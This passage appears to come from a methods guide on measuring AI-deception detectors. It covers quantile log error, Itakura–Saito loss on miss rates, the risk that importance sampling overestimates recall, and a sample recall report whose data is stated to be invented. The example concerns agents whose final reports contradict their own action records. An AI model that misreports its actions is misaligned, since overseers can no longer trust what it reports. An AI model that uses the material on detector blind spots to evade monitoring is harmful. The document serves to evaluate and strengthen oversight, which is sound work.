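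They use the quantile log error instead. For each run, they calculate |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and the truth, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error. They then report the 95th percentile over all runs. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of runs came within a factor of ten of the truth. In the two-route example the value is 1, and 50 runs would usually be enough to find this. But the measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, so it wouldn't reveal the estimates that are 90 times too high. It also requires the true probability, so a tester can calculate it only for validation events.

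### Reporting a detector's recall

When estimating how often a dangerous event occurs, an underestimate is usually more harmful than an overestimate. The reverse is true for a detector's recall, because an overestimate may lead people to rely on a detector that misses many cases. Suppose a developer reports 99% recall when the true recall is 90%. The reported figure is only a tenth too high, but the detector would miss 100 out of 1,000 cases of deception instead of the expected 10.

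Scoring the miss rate is therefore better than scoring recall. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, reporting 99% recall when true recall is 90% gives a loss of 6.7, and reporting 90% when it is 99% gives a loss of 1.4. Reporting 100% gives an infinite loss if the detector misses anything at all. Importance sampling is likely to overestimate recall, which is the more dangerous error, if the proposal and the detector were built from the same examples, because the kinds of deception that the proposal rarely draws will often be those that the detector misses.

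A recall figure means little unless the developer explains how they obtained it. The table shows what a useful report would include, using the earlier example of 10 million transcripts. The details of the judge and the incidents are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | All 10 million agent transcripts from one month of use |
| Event definition | The agent's final report contradicts its record of actions, and the agent had seen the relevant record |
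| Detector and threshold | A linear probe that flags 0.1% of transcripts, with a false-positive rate of about 0.09% |
| Judge | Two reviewers, who wrongly accepted none of 300 harmless test transcripts (an error rate of up to 1%) |
| Proposal and weights | Random samples of 500 flagged transcripts (weight 20) and 5,000 unflagged ones (weight 1,998) |
| Distinct true cases | 50 caught, from 20 separate incidents, and none missed; all arose unprompted |
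| Estimate and 95% interval | Recall between about 16% and nearly 100% |
| Validation | Results on planted cases, with their frequency and how they were made |

The same data could be reported as "100% recall on 50 cases", which would be accurate but very misleading, because all 50 come from flagged transcripts. The interval is also too narrow if its calculation assumes the 50 transcripts are independent, since they come from 20 incidents.

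If the weights vary within each group, the report should also give the largest share of the total weight that any one case holds. An estimate that depends mostly on one transcript could be far off if the judge got that transcript wrong. The report should list induced cases in a separate row with their own recall, because combining them with unprompted cases could hide that the detector works only on induced lies.
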